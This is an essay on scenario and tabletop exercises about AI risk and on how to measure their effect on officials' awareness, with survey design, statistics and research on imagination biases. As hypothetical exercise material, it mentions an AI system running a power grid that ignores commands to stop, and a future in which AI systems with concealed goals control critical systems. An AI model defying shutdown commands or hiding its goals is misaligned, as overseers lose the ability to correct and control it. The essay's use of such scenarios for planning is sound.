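# Effects of Scenario Exercises on Decision-Makers' Awareness of AI Risks

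## What scenario exercises are and what they are meant to change

A scenario exercise is a structured activity in which people work through one or more descriptions of possible futures. American military planners developed the technique after the Second World War, and large companies took it up from the late 1960s. Governments, AI companies and research institutes now run such exercises about artificial intelligence. The organisers usually hope that decision-makers, meaning people whose position gives them a say over policy, budgets or corporate strategy, will take some future risk or opportunity more seriously afterwards. A decision-maker can take a risk more seriously and still misjudge it or do nothing about it.

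### The forms an exercise takes

Scenario planning means building or using several contrasting futures to test plans and assumptions, without forecasting which will occur. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2025) describes a chemical producer, Alchemy, that drew up four futures for its Asia-Pacific supply chain around 2011. Its managers tested their existing strategy against all four and prioritized projects that would succeed in several of them. By mid-2014 those projects had advanced smoothly, and the company was suspending projects that made sense in only one future.

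A tabletop exercise is a facilitated session, usually a few hours long, in which players take roles and decide how to respond to an unfolding scenario. For example, eight officials might sit around a table, one playing the prime minister and another the head of the cyber agency. The facilitator hands them a message in which a power company reports that the AI system balancing its grid has ignored two commands to stop. They debate and decide how to respond, and twenty minutes later they learn the consequences in a simulated phone call. *Exercise Descriptions*, a guide from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), distinguishes a basic version, in which the scenario stays fixed while the group works through a list of problems, from a more advanced one, in which scripted messages keep changing the situation and the facilitator incorporates the players' decisions into the story. FEMA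 uses the word "game" only for simulations with explicit rules and data, often between competing teams.

A foresight programme is a standing or repeated effort, usually by a government, to study possible futures and use the results in policy. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) comes from such a programme. In 2023 the office asked more than 70 experts which factors were both most important and most uncertain for the future of AI, and settled on five. Combining two extreme outcomes for each factor gave 32 possible futures. Staff removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 update adds job losses as a sixth factor and again describes five futures. They range from "Slow Burn", in which AI progress slows and disrupts less than people expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI systems with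 concealed goals control critical systems. Departments can then use briefings and workshops to work out what each future would mean for their policies.

A programme like this differs from a one-off report in that it is repeated and has a route into policy. OECD (2023) guidance on building such systems lists demand from senior people, a clear mandate, skills, institutional arrangements, a place in policymaking, and a way to learn from results. In practice, the forms are combined. For example, a foresight team may write the scenarios that another department's staff use in a tabletop exercise.

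### Kahn, Wack and the Shell story

Herman Kahn joined the RAND Corporation, the US Air Force's research arm, in 1947. Nobody had ever fought the kind of nuclear war that planners expected, so preparing for it fell to theorists rather than generals, according to Farsight's *The eccentric world of Herman Kahn*. Kahn founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank, in 1961. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces how the institute then took scenarios from thermonuclear strategy to multinational corporations, whose planners had begun to suspect that their forecasts could only extend past trends.

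Royal Dutch Shell was one of those corporations. Two of its planners, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, took part in an experimental exercise at Hudson in 1967, according to Jenny Andersson's *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archives. Shell later brought Wack into its central planning group to win the attention of its most senior executives (Harvard Business Review, 2013).

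Wack (1985) recounts in *Scenarios* that his team's first set contained four plausible, internally consistent, quantified futures, but top management could find no use for them. The planners then compared each oil-producing country's reserves with its ability to spend oil income productively. No country had plenty of both. The producers with the most oil to spare had good reason to leave it in the ground, so the planners began to think a supply squeeze was already on its way.

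In September 1972 the planners presented this analysis alongside a second set of scenarios, in which enough energy somehow stayed available. They built the second set to show how much would have to go right. One of these, the "three-miracles" scenario, required large oil discoveries in every producing province at once. Shell's exploration staff put the chance at 30% for each province. If the outcomes in just four provinces were independent, the chance of success in all four would be 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%.

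The presentations went well, but over the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on them. Wack concluded that he had been aiming at the wrong target. Managers decide within a mental model of how the world works, which he called the "microcosm", and a scenario that left it unchanged would be "like water on a stone". He built the 1973 scenarios, which preceded the oil embargo that October, to change the model itself.

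The field's founding story is an anecdote rather than a test. By Wack's own account, the events of October convinced any managers who still doubted, so nobody can separate the effect of the scenarios from the effect of the embargo. There was also no identical company without scenarios to compare Shell with. The story is subject to selection as well, because people retell it only since the price shock happened. A planning team that prepared just as carefully for a shock that never came would be unlikely to become famous. Shell's later record is mixed. Schoemaker and Phadnis point out that the company failed to anticipate the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989, long after it had adopted the method.

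Andersson raises a different doubt. She describes a "mythologization" of the scenarios by Wack's followers and argues that Shell also used them to persuade outsiders. Its planners took the early ones to British and American policymakers to warn them about OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, and later ones projected a future in which multinational oil companies still had the leading role. Organisers of AI exercises who have a stake in what players conclude can likewise choose which futures the players see.

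### What awareness consists of

Wack wanted to change managers' assumptions. Organisers of AI exercises more often speak of raising awareness, by which they mean knowing that a risk or opportunity exists, how it could come about and why it deserves attention now. Awareness in this sense involves several beliefs, and an exercise can change one without changing the others. For example, an exercise in which criminals use AI to shut down hospital computer systems might convince participants that the risk exists without convincing them that it deserves attention now.

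| Part of awareness | What a health minister might say once it has changed |
|---|---|
| Existence of the risk | "I had no idea anyone could do that." |
| A route by which it could happen | "They would get in through the appointments software, and the backups run on the same network." |
| Probability | "I would have said one in fifty this decade. Now I would say one in ten." |
| Confidence in that probability | "I still say one in ten, but I would no longer be shocked by one in three." |
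| Priority against other concerns | "This goes ahead of the new payroll system." |
| Range of outcomes considered | "I had pictured only the attack. We could use the same tools to find the holes first." |

Wack encountered this gap between knowing that something could happen and knowing how it would happen. Shell's executives knew that oil supply and prices could change, and they routinely took large gambles on uncertain drilling. His first scenarios presented what he called raw uncertainties, without explaining how one thing would lead to another. The later analysis of producers' interests explained those links.

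A risk's priority can also change without any change in how likely it seems. A minister may move a risk up the agenda because its consequences look worse than before. Some exercises deliberately do not estimate probability. The Government Office for Science, for example, places the likelihood of its five AI futures outside the scope of its work. Participants will probably still form their own impressions of what is likely, and nobody checks those impressions.

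The range of outcomes is easy to forget, and Britain's experience with pandemics shows the harm this can do. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) examined a government that knew a pandemic could come and had a national strategy from 2011, but the strategy was for influenza. Officials thought it would adapt to other respiratory diseases ("ready for flu, ready for anything"), and the chief medical officer of the time could not recall any debate about including them. NHS England had a separate programme for dangerous infectious diseases, in which testing, tracing and isolating were routine, but nobody connected it to the strategy. Neither covered Covid-19, and the government all but abandoned its strategy. The Inquiry believes planners should have worked through many kinds of outbreak, with fatality rates from 0.01% to 10% and beyond.

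The range of scenarios should also include opportunities. A tabletop exercise that covers only disasters can leave players more worried and less broadly informed, because they never consider futures in which AI speeds up medical research or public services.

### From the exercise to policy

Even a good scenario exercise changes policy only if several steps succeed. The exercise has to change what individual participants think, and they have to reach a shared understanding with their colleagues. The organisation then has to keep that understanding in its budgets and routines after the participants have moved on, and someone with authority has to turn it into policy. Any of these steps can fail even when all the earlier ones have succeeded.

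Joan Pritchard, an invented deputy director in an energy ministry, spends three hours in the tabletop exercise about the grid system that doesn't follow instructions. She plays her part well and enjoys herself, but her beliefs don't change. She is worried that month about a gas contract, which the scenario didn't address. Wack had the same problem even in his later years at Shell. Managers ignored some of his team's scenarios, and he blamed the planners for not designing them around the managers' deepest concerns.

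Suppose instead that the exercise convinces her. She drafts a note to the ministry's board but never sends it, because she has no data to support it and fears looking as if she got the idea from films. Schoemaker and Phadnis saw similar hesitation among senior managers at a large American transport company. The managers had lively discussions about the future of electric trucks but hesitated to present their scenarios to top executives; one engineer explained that they were trained to argue from evidence. Secrecy can also stop an exercise's lessons from reaching others. In 2016 the British government ran Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a deadly influenza pandemic, which found that the country was not sufficiently prepared for a severe one. The Covid-19 Inquiry heard that the exercise's lessons were kept secret from local government, as Peters, in *Lloyd*, reported for the magazine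 The MJ.

Suppose Pritchard sends the note and the board agrees with all of it. Eighteen months later, she works on farm subsidies, two board members have retired, and her successor comes across the grid AI scenarios in a shared folder. Something similar happened in another of Schoemaker and Phadnis's cases, at an American city's water utility. The planning team wrote diverse scenarios of supply and demand, but most operational managers did not know what to do with them. When someone proposed a new round ten years later, few people were interested.

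The ministry might rehearse the scenario every year and keep a trained team, and still see the finance ministry refuse to pay for manual backup controls. This last link appears weak in many countries. The OECD's *Towards anticipatory governance guidelines for public sector organisations* reports that systematic use of foresight and related methods is not widespread in governments, and that where such work exists, it is insufficiently connected to policy development. In Britain, the Covid-19 Inquiry's findings included a failure to learn fully from past exercises, according to a summary by NHS Providers (2024). The Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* calls for governments to publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise, followed by an action plan with specific steps, unless national security prevents it. Publication would have put the Cygnus findings in front of local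 councils, but it would not help when an exercise had failed to convince a participant.

### Awareness, accuracy and action

In the version where the exercise convinces Pritchard, she might put the chance of a serious AI-caused blackout in the next decade at 2% beforehand and 30% afterwards. She is now more aware of the risk, but whether she judges it better depends on her calibration, which is how closely her stated probabilities match how often events occur. If she is well calibrated, about three in ten of the things she calls 30% likely will happen. If such blackouts strike 4% of comparable countries in a decade, her estimate was off by two percentage points before the exercise and 26 after it. If they strike 25%, it was off by 23 points before and only five after. She would be equally alarmed after the exercise in either case, so her alarm doesn't show whether her estimate improved.

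Action is separate from awareness. At least two-thirds of Shell's decision centres heard a sound analysis and carried on as before. The British government did act on pandemic risk, with a strategy and a programme board, but it based these on too narrow a view of what might happen.

Many scenario planners would object to calibration as a standard. The Government Office for Science argues that deep uncertainty, unlike ordinary risk, cannot be resolved with more data or calculated probabilities. Harvard Business Review says Shell's scenarios were never really about predicting the future. The purposes FEMA lists for a tabletop exercise include general awareness, tested plans and changed perceptions, but not a better estimate of likelihood. The objection has merit, because planners don't need probabilities to recommend a policy that works in all five of the British AI futures.

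Few policies are like that. Suppose manual backup controls for the grid cost £100 million and would prevent a £2 billion loss. On cost alone, they are worth buying only if the chance of the loss is above 5%. If the exercise raises Pritchard's estimate from 2% to 30%, she will go from rejecting the controls to fighting for them, even if nobody mentioned a number. If the true chance is 4%, a vivid exercise will have led the ministry to make a bad purchase.

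## How a change in awareness is measured

Nobody can observe awareness directly, so organisers who want to know whether an exercise changed it have to measure something that people say or do instead, and then rule out other explanations for any change in that measure. Few organisers have much practice at this. *Applying Evaluation Thinking and Practice to Foresight* (Gardner, Barela and Bontoux, 2024), a guide for the Association of Professional Futurists, cites a survey of the association's members in which only about 30% of respondents had some expertise in evaluation and were using it. The guide adds that many evaluations start when a programme is already running or has ended, which is too late to collect a "before" answer.

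### Seven instruments

Self-rated learning is the easiest to measure. Participants answer a question such as "How much did today improve your understanding of AI risks?" on a scale from 1 to 5. Their answers show whether they found the session worthwhile, which organisers need to know, but are weak evidence of learning. A participant can feel much better informed and still be unable to describe one way an AI system could black out a city.

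A more definite measure is the probability that participants give for a defined event by a fixed date, such as an AI system causing a blackout that affects a million people in their country before 2036. Organisers can compare the numbers before and after the exercise, and may eventually be able to check them against events. A probability does not show whether the person knows how the blackout would happen or thinks the risk deserves funding, and some people write 50% when they mean they have no idea. Officials often prefer words such as "likely" to numbers, but this may matter less than one would expect. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses 63,130 probability judgements by 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. A random subset of the answers used verbal terms that the US Intelligence Community recommends, and the results were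 much the same.

Organisers need to measure confidence separately, which they can do by asking participants for a range around their best guess. A fall in confidence can be a good result if participants began overconfident. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had made every judgement with less certainty. An organiser who counts rising confidence as success would give a lower score to an exercise that reduced overconfidence.

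Participants can also rank the risk against other problems they handle, which can show changes in priority that their probability estimates would miss. A ranking doesn't show the size of the change, and a risk can move up because a higher-ranked problem was resolved. Joan Pritchard, the invented energy official, might rank grid AI higher in June simply because she signed her gas contract in May. Asking participants to divide an imaginary £10 million among the same problems would also show the size of the change, although people spend imaginary money more freely than real money.

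All these questions name the risk, so even someone who had never thought of it will have an opinion after reading them. Organisers can instead hand out a blank sheet and ask what could go wrong, and what could go right, in the participant's field over the next ten years. The number and variety of entries show how wide a range of outcomes the person considers. The number alone is easy to inflate, since "hackers", "Russian hackers" and "bored teenage hackers" are three versions of the same idea. Somebody therefore has to sort the entries into kinds, preferably without knowing which sheets date from before the exercise. People also list whatever is fresh in their minds, so they will write down AI after an afternoon spent on it but may not a week later.

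To find out whether participants know how a risk could come about, organisers can have them draw it. A health official might draw an arrow from the appointments software to the hospital network, another from the network to the backups, and a third from the backups to cancelled operations. Comparing the drawing with one by specialists shows which links are missing. The exercise takes perhaps twenty minutes per person and a good deal of work afterwards. A participant with a good memory can reproduce the facilitator's slide without believing it, and a drawing with more arrows is not necessarily more accurate.

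Later behaviour, such as budgets, staff time or newly commissioned studies, is the most convincing evidence and the slowest to arrive. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, randomly gave deputy ministers in Pakistan either a popular book on econometrics (the statistics of cause and effect) or a self-help book as a placebo, and then gave them a training workshop. Mehmood (2022) reports that training in econometrics raised the officials' commissioning of randomised trials by 300%. Few ministries offer such a clear measure. Budgets change for many reasons, and an official who has changed her mind may have no money to reallocate. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, in *How Research Affects Policy*, measured how much Brazilian municipal policymakers would pay to learn research findings, which falls between measuring opinions and measuring budgets. The organisers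 of an AI exercise could offer an optional briefing a month later and count who attends.

### How wording changes the answer

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, asked 139 students, most of them in computing, about AI risks in two ways. The students first rated their concern about twelve named risks, such as job displacement and autonomous weapons, from 1 to 5, and their ratings averaged 3.70. They also rated the risk of ten realistic applications, such as a smart-home assistant that learns its user's habits, without being told what might go wrong. Those ratings averaged 2.98. On privacy, for example, the students rated the named risk 3.98 and the smart-home assistant 3.14.

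Yu and colleagues conclude that students can recognise a risk in the abstract and then fail to spot it in a concrete setting. They may be right, but one question asked about "concern" and the other about "perceived risk", and a person can, without contradiction, worry a lot about privacy in general and very little about one household gadget. The most abstract item, "general AI risks", averaged only 2.99, about the same as the applications, so the higher ratings seem to come from naming a specific harm rather than from abstractness itself. The participants were also volunteers from one university's circle, and ministers might answer differently.

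Even so, the gap is a concern for survey design. If an organiser asked these students to rate a few AI applications on arrival and a list of named risks on departure, she would report a rise of 0.72 points on a five-point scale although nobody had changed their mind. Each question therefore has to appear in the same words and the same order every time.

It also matters whether a question describes an event as happening or not happening. The security officials were especially prone to believe false statements. Statements to which they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, an error of 33 percentage points, while those to which they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, an error of 22 points. If every item in a questionnaire described a disaster occurring, the results would mix this tendency with beliefs about AI, so it makes sense to phrase about half the items to say that the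 disaster does not occur.

### Why answers can rise without the exercise

In a before-and-after design, organisers question the same people before and after an exercise and attribute any difference in their answers to the exercise. Several other factors can also change those answers.

A demand effect can inflate reported concern, because participants sense what the organisers hope to hear. After three hours with people who plainly care about AI risk, players can easily tell that the polite answer to "Has your concern increased?" is yes. It helps if somebody other than the organisers sends the questionnaire some days later and promises anonymity. Organisers can also ask about topics that the exercise didn't cover. If concern about volcanic ash rises as much as concern about AI, the scenario is an unlikely cause. Gardner and colleagues mention a similar device, the "survey with placebo", in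 which evaluators compare real foresight groups with one that does not exist.

Self-selection is a problem even when everyone answers honestly. Officials who volunteer for an AI exercise are probably already interested in the subject, so their reactions are weak evidence of how their colleagues would react. Comparing them with colleagues who declined would be even less informative. The survey of security officials largely avoided this problem. Four military and defence colleges included the survey in their core curricula and gave each participant individual feedback on their biases, and more than 90% took part in most cohorts.

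If organisers invite the people who scored lowest on a survey of concern about AI, the group's average will tend to be higher on a second survey even if the exercise has no effect. This is regression to the mean. Some of those invited really are unconcerned, but others misread a question or were in a hurry, and would score closer to the average on another day. Suppose a ministry's staff average 5 out of 10, the invited group averages 2, and scores on the two surveys have the same spread and a correlation of 0.7. The group's expected second score is then 5 − 0.7 × 3 = 2.9, a rise of 0.9 points without any exercise.

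News can also raise concern, as the oil embargo did among Shell's remaining doubters. If an AI system disrupts an airport between the two surveys, concern will rise whether or not the exercise had any effect. A control group of comparable people is exposed to the same news, so subtracting its change from the participants' change removes most of the news's effect. Choosing the control group from the same list of low scorers as the participants corrects for regression to the mean in the same way.

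Comparing self-ratings from before and after an exercise can mislead if the exercise changes the standard by which people judge themselves, which researchers call response shift. An official might rate her understanding of AI at 4 out of 5, discover during the exercise how much she didn't know, and rate herself 3 afterwards. Her rating would fall even though she had learned a lot. Howard (1980), in *Response-Shift Bias*, warned that this can spoil even a true experiment if it relies on self-ratings. He and his colleagues had seen it in a US Air Force course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic at the end, and interviews showed that the course had changed their view of how dogmatic they had been at the start.

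The meaning of an answer changes less between surveys when the question is about the world than when it is about the respondent. For example, a 10% chance of a defined blackout means the same thing in March and in April.

### Rating "before" afterwards

People's standards for rating themselves can change between a survey before an exercise and one after it, a problem called response shift. A popular remedy is to survey people only at the end and have them rate both their current awareness and their awareness before the exercise. UW–Madison Division of Extension's *Retrospective Post-then-Pre* (2021) recommends this method, saying that it reduces or eliminates response shift. The method also saves organisers a survey, which may explain some of its appeal.

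The agricultural research organisation CIAT used the format after training people in IMPACT, a model for studying future food production and trade. Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT's *Foresight IMPACT model training* (2024) reports that 20 of the 35 people who received the survey replied. Depending on the question, their average ratings of their own knowledge and confidence were between 39% and 53% for "before" and between 70% and 78% for "after". These percentages are neither test scores nor shares of people. Mishra, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), who adapted the questionnaire for a course in India, scored "very low" as 20 and "very high" as 100. On that scale, the average ratings of CIAT's trainees rose from between "low" and "medium" to between "medium" and "high".

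This survey is reasonable as feedback for the trainers, which was part of its purpose, but it is weak evidence that the training worked. Nobody recorded what the trainees thought beforehand, there was no control group, and 15 people did not reply. Trainees who liked their teachers but learned nothing could have produced the same figures.

Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen (2011), in *Measures of Program Effectiveness Based on Retrospective Pretest Data*, show how much a questionnaire's layout can inflate a result. They analysed answers from 139 people on a leadership course. Some trainees rated "now" and "then" side by side, item by item. Others completed all the "now" ratings and put them in an envelope before starting on "then". For the skills the course taught, the side-by-side form produced gains of 1.05 to 1.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average), and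 the separate forms produced gains of 0.69 to 0.74.

The trainees also rated how absorbing they found their work, a topic the course did not cover, and on the side-by-side form they still reported a gain of 0.41 to 0.42. Nimon and colleagues list several possible reasons. People may assume that training works and adjust their memory of how they were before to fit, or they may want to justify the days they spent or to look improved. Separate forms reduced the false gain to between 0.23 and 0.34.

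Organisers can collect both kinds of "before" rating. One group of trainees rated how clearly they set goals at 5.40 out of 7 at the start and 5.90 at the end, and then, on a separate form, recalled their starting level as 5.21. The gain was 0.50 from the original rating and 0.69 from the recalled one. The trainees may have changed their standard for clear goal-setting, or they may have underrated their earlier selves in a way that exaggerated their progress. Having both figures at least shows how much the measured gain depends on which explanation is right.

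### People who do not reply

Missing replies make the results of an exercise more uncertain than most reports acknowledge. Suppose that 100 people attend, 40 answer both surveys, and 24 of those 40 put a higher probability on the risk afterwards. The organisers cannot conclude that 60% of participants moved up, because they don't know whether the other 60 people did. The true share could be anywhere from 24%, if none of those 60 moved up, to 84%, if all of them did.

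That range is 60 percentage points wide because 60% of participants did not answer. A bigger event with the same response rate would not narrow it. If 90 of the 100 had answered and 54 had moved up, the share among respondents would still be 60%, but the share among all 100 would be between 54% and 64%.

People who disliked an exercise are probably less likely to fill in its questionnaire, so the reported average gain will often be too high. The CIAT trainees who replied reported an average gain of around 30 points. If the 15 who did not reply gained nothing, the average for all 35 was about 17. An organiser who can't persuade everyone to reply can telephone a small random sample of those who didn't and find out whether they differ. Control groups need the same care, because their members have even less reason to reply.

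### How many people a study needs

A study can also fail because it is too small. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means that if a real effect of a given size exists, the study would detect it four times out of five. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of people needed in each arm, meaning the exercise group and the control group, is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. For an effect of half a standard deviation this gives 63, and a small correction brings it to 64. In the student survey, answers to a single question had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so half of one is 0.6. That is smaller than the 0.72 points that separated the two ways of asking.

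This calculation assumes that participants' answers are independent, but people in a tabletop exercise hear the same facilitator and the same outspoken colleague, so their answers become more alike. Twelve people in one session therefore provide less information than twelve people questioned separately. The correction is to multiply the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in a session and ρ is the correlation between answers within a session. With sessions of 12 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1. Each arm then needs 64 × 2.1, or about 135 people, which means 12 sessions.

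Fewer people are needed if organisers assign them one by one and the control group never meets. Only the exercise group's answers then cluster, and roughly 100 people per arm are enough. A survey beforehand also reduces the number needed. If people's earlier answers correlate at 0.7 with their later ones, adjusting for them removes about half of the unexplained variation (0.7² = 0.49), which would reduce the original 64 to about 33. Two groups of a dozen could reliably detect only an effect of about 1.2 standard deviations or more. A single tabletop exercise with one table of officials can produce useful notes on what they said, but it can't establish an average effect of ordinary size.

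### A design that busy officials would accept

Officials may resent giving up an afternoon to be in a control group. A waiting list avoids this problem because everyone who signs up eventually takes part in the exercise. The organisers draw lots to decide who goes first, and those still waiting serve as the control group.

| When | First group | Waiting group |
|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | Fifteen-minute survey | The same survey |
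| Week 2 | Exercise | Ordinary work |
| Week 3 | Survey | The same survey |
| Month 6 | Survey, plus a check of budgets and staff time | The same survey and check |
| Month 7 | Personal feedback | Personal feedback, then the exercise |

The second group has to wait until after the six-month survey to take part. If it takes part in month two, the organisers can still measure the immediate effect, but they have no comparison group to show whether it lasted. Colleagues may talk to each other over six months, so when people share an office it is safer to assign whole departments by lot, though this requires more participants. The waiting group also knows it is waiting, so the design doesn't remove demand effects. The organisers could follow the example of the self-help book in Pakistan and give the waiting group a flood exercise in week 2.

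That trial is a useful precedent because senior officials agreed to be randomised. It was easier to arrange because teaching had moved online during the pandemic, according to the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?*. Márquez and Scartascini (2026), in *Training Minds, Shaping Policies*, avoided making a control group wait for the training. Public officials in Latin America and the Caribbean all took the same online course in behavioural economics, and the researchers randomly assigned them to take a seven-item test either before or after it. Comparing the two groups' scores gives an estimate of the course's effect, and since each person takes the test only once, practice doesn't affect the scores. Organisers of a one-off exercise could easily copy this design. However, it can't provide a six-month comparison, because by then everyone has had the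 course, and it overstates the effect if weaker participants drop out before the later test.

The surveys should include probability questions that somebody can later mark. The usual mark is the Brier score, the average squared gap between what a person said and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the stated probability for question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Someone who says 30% scores 0.09 if the event does not happen and 0.49 if it does.

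This gives a way to test Pritchard's move from 2% to 30% on the chance of a serious AI-caused blackout. If such blackouts strike 4% of comparable countries, her expected score gets worse, from about 0.039 to 0.106. If they strike 25%, it improves from about 0.240 to 0.190. One blackout question can't distinguish between these cases, so she needs to answer a few dozen questions, as the security officials did with 30 to 40 each. The score also mixes calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. A person who says 50% to everything is perfectly calibrated if half the events occur, but their answers don't show which events are more likely. Organisers can check calibration separately by grouping the answers by stated probability and counting how often the events in each group happened.

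Most of the AI risks that worry organisers lie years away, so forecasts about them can't be scored before the evaluation's funding ends. Organisers can also ask about current facts, which they can mark at once, and about events due within six months. For example, they could ask whether a particular regulator already has powers over AI in power grids, and whether it will use them within six months. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* found similar biases on current facts and on forecasts, which supports using one as a rough guide to the other. Accurate short-range forecasts are still only indirect evidence that someone is right about a catastrophe in 2036. The long-range questions belong in the survey because they show what people believe.

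Offering officials their marks can also encourage them to take part, since those who would ignore a satisfaction form may well want to know how overconfident they are. The organisers should withhold the marks until they have collected the six-month answers. In the study of security officials, two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence, so early feedback could improve both groups' scores and hide the exercise's effect.

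## How imagining a future changes judgements about it

People who take part in a scenario exercise spend hours picturing an event that may never happen. Picturing an event tends to make it seem more likely, even to people who have learned nothing new about it. After an exercise, an official may raise her estimate of the chance of an AI-caused blackout because of what she learned, how vividly she pictured the blackout, or both.

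### Ease of imagining as a clue to probability

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a mental shortcut they called the availability heuristic. It works fairly well because common things are usually easier to recall than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. In one of their experiments, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 people chose the first for most of them. Words that start with K, such as "kitchen", are easier to think of than words with K as the third letter, such as "acknowledge".

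People cannot recall examples of an event that has never happened. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that they instead make up a story that leads from the present to the event, and judge how likely the event is by how easily the story comes to mind and how plausible it seems. *The Simulation Heuristic* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1981) compared this to running a simulation. A person sets up the situation in her mind and lets it run. If it reaches an outcome easily, she takes that as a sign that the real world would too.

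Joan Pritchard, the invented energy official, might try to imagine an AI system blacking out the country, get stuck at the point where an engineer switches the system off, and conclude that such a blackout is unlikely. During the exercise, the facilitator mentions that the engineers who knew how to run the grid by hand have retired. She can now imagine the whole sequence, and the blackout seems much more likely to her. That detail should raise her estimate if the engineers really have retired. But she would find the blackout just as easy to imagine if the facilitator had made the detail up to keep the game moving, even though she would have learned nothing about how likely a blackout is.

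*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991), a review of experiments on imagining and explaining, offers a somewhat different account. To imagine an outcome, people temporarily assume that it is true and then consider how well it fits what they know. On this view, any task that makes people treat a possibility as true will raise their confidence in it. Players in a tabletop exercise do this for an entire afternoon, because the exercise doesn't work if they keep objecting that the AI system would never ignore a command.

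### Experiments with imagined outcomes

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning it. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his victory as more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had recently won the championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in the win–loss record they predicted. In both experiments, also asking students to explain the outcome made no further difference.

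In 1982 Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter showed that imagining an event could affect people's behaviour as well as their beliefs about how likely it was. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012; first published in 1985) recounts that people in the study who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. In another part of the study, researchers went door to door and either told residents about the benefits of cable television or asked them to imagine enjoying those benefits. Two to six weeks later, 47.4% of residents who had imagined the service subscribed, against 19.5% of those who had only heard about it.

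These percentages are consistent with groups of 38 and 41 people. If those were the group sizes, the true difference could be from about 8 to 48 percentage points. The residents who imagined having cable wanted it more, but they were no more likely to think it would become popular. Imagining also affected some of the football students' predictions more than others. Because imagining can change one judgement without changing a closely related one, an organiser who asks only one question could easily miss an effect or exaggerate it.

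Sherman and colleagues then tested what happens when an event is hard to imagine. They told students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some read that it caused symptoms most people can picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, while others read about obscure symptoms, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the easily pictured symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease, while those who struggled to imagine the obscure ones thought they were less likely to. People seem to treat difficulty in imagining an event as evidence that it won't happen.

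An AI exercise can therefore backfire. Officials who try and fail to picture how a system on a server could gain control of anything may leave less worried than when they arrived, even though they have learned only that the scenario was badly written.

### Why detail makes a story more convincing

A scenario writer usually makes a story convincing by adding steps and details. Each addition can only make the complete story less likely, because one more thing has to happen. If a story has five steps and each is 80% likely given that the previous ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is

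0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

or 33%. It may feel closer to 80%. Kahneman and Tversky observed informally that a story's plausibility depends much more on its weakest link than on the number of links. A ten-step story made of equally likely steps would have only an 11% chance of coming true, and might feel just as solid.

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be completely suspended. The geometric mean of the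 estimates was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Adding a plausible cause more than tripled the estimate, although a suspension for any reason must be at least as likely as a suspension accompanied by an invasion.

Expertise in the subject did little to prevent this error. Practising doctors ranked symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. On average, 91% ranked a common symptom plus a rare one as more likely than the rare symptom alone, although two symptoms together cannot be more likely than either one.

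Asking for counts instead of percentages helped much more. When students estimated what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. Only 25% did so when asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, and only 11% when they also first estimated how many of the men were over 55. Organisers of an AI exercise could likewise ask, "Out of 100 countries like ours, how many would have a serious blackout in the next ten years? In how many would an AI system cause it?"

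The 33% in the earlier example is the chance of one particular story. Its outcome may be more likely than that, because other stories can lead to it too. Kahneman and Tversky suspected that people overrate the chance of events for which they can find one good scenario and underrate the chance of events that could happen in many unlikely ways. For example, a grid with twenty independent weak points, each with a 3% chance of failing in a decade, has a 46% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.97²⁰), though no single failure would make a gripping exercise. They also expected people to favour scenarios that depend on dramatic events and to underestimate slow change. For example, it is easier to stage an AI system defying a command than people gradually losing the skills needed to run a grid without it.

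Tversky and Kahneman argued that producing one compelling scenario may make it harder to think of others, particularly ones that end differently. Scenario planning uses several contrasting futures partly to guard against this.

### Spelling out the routes to an outcome

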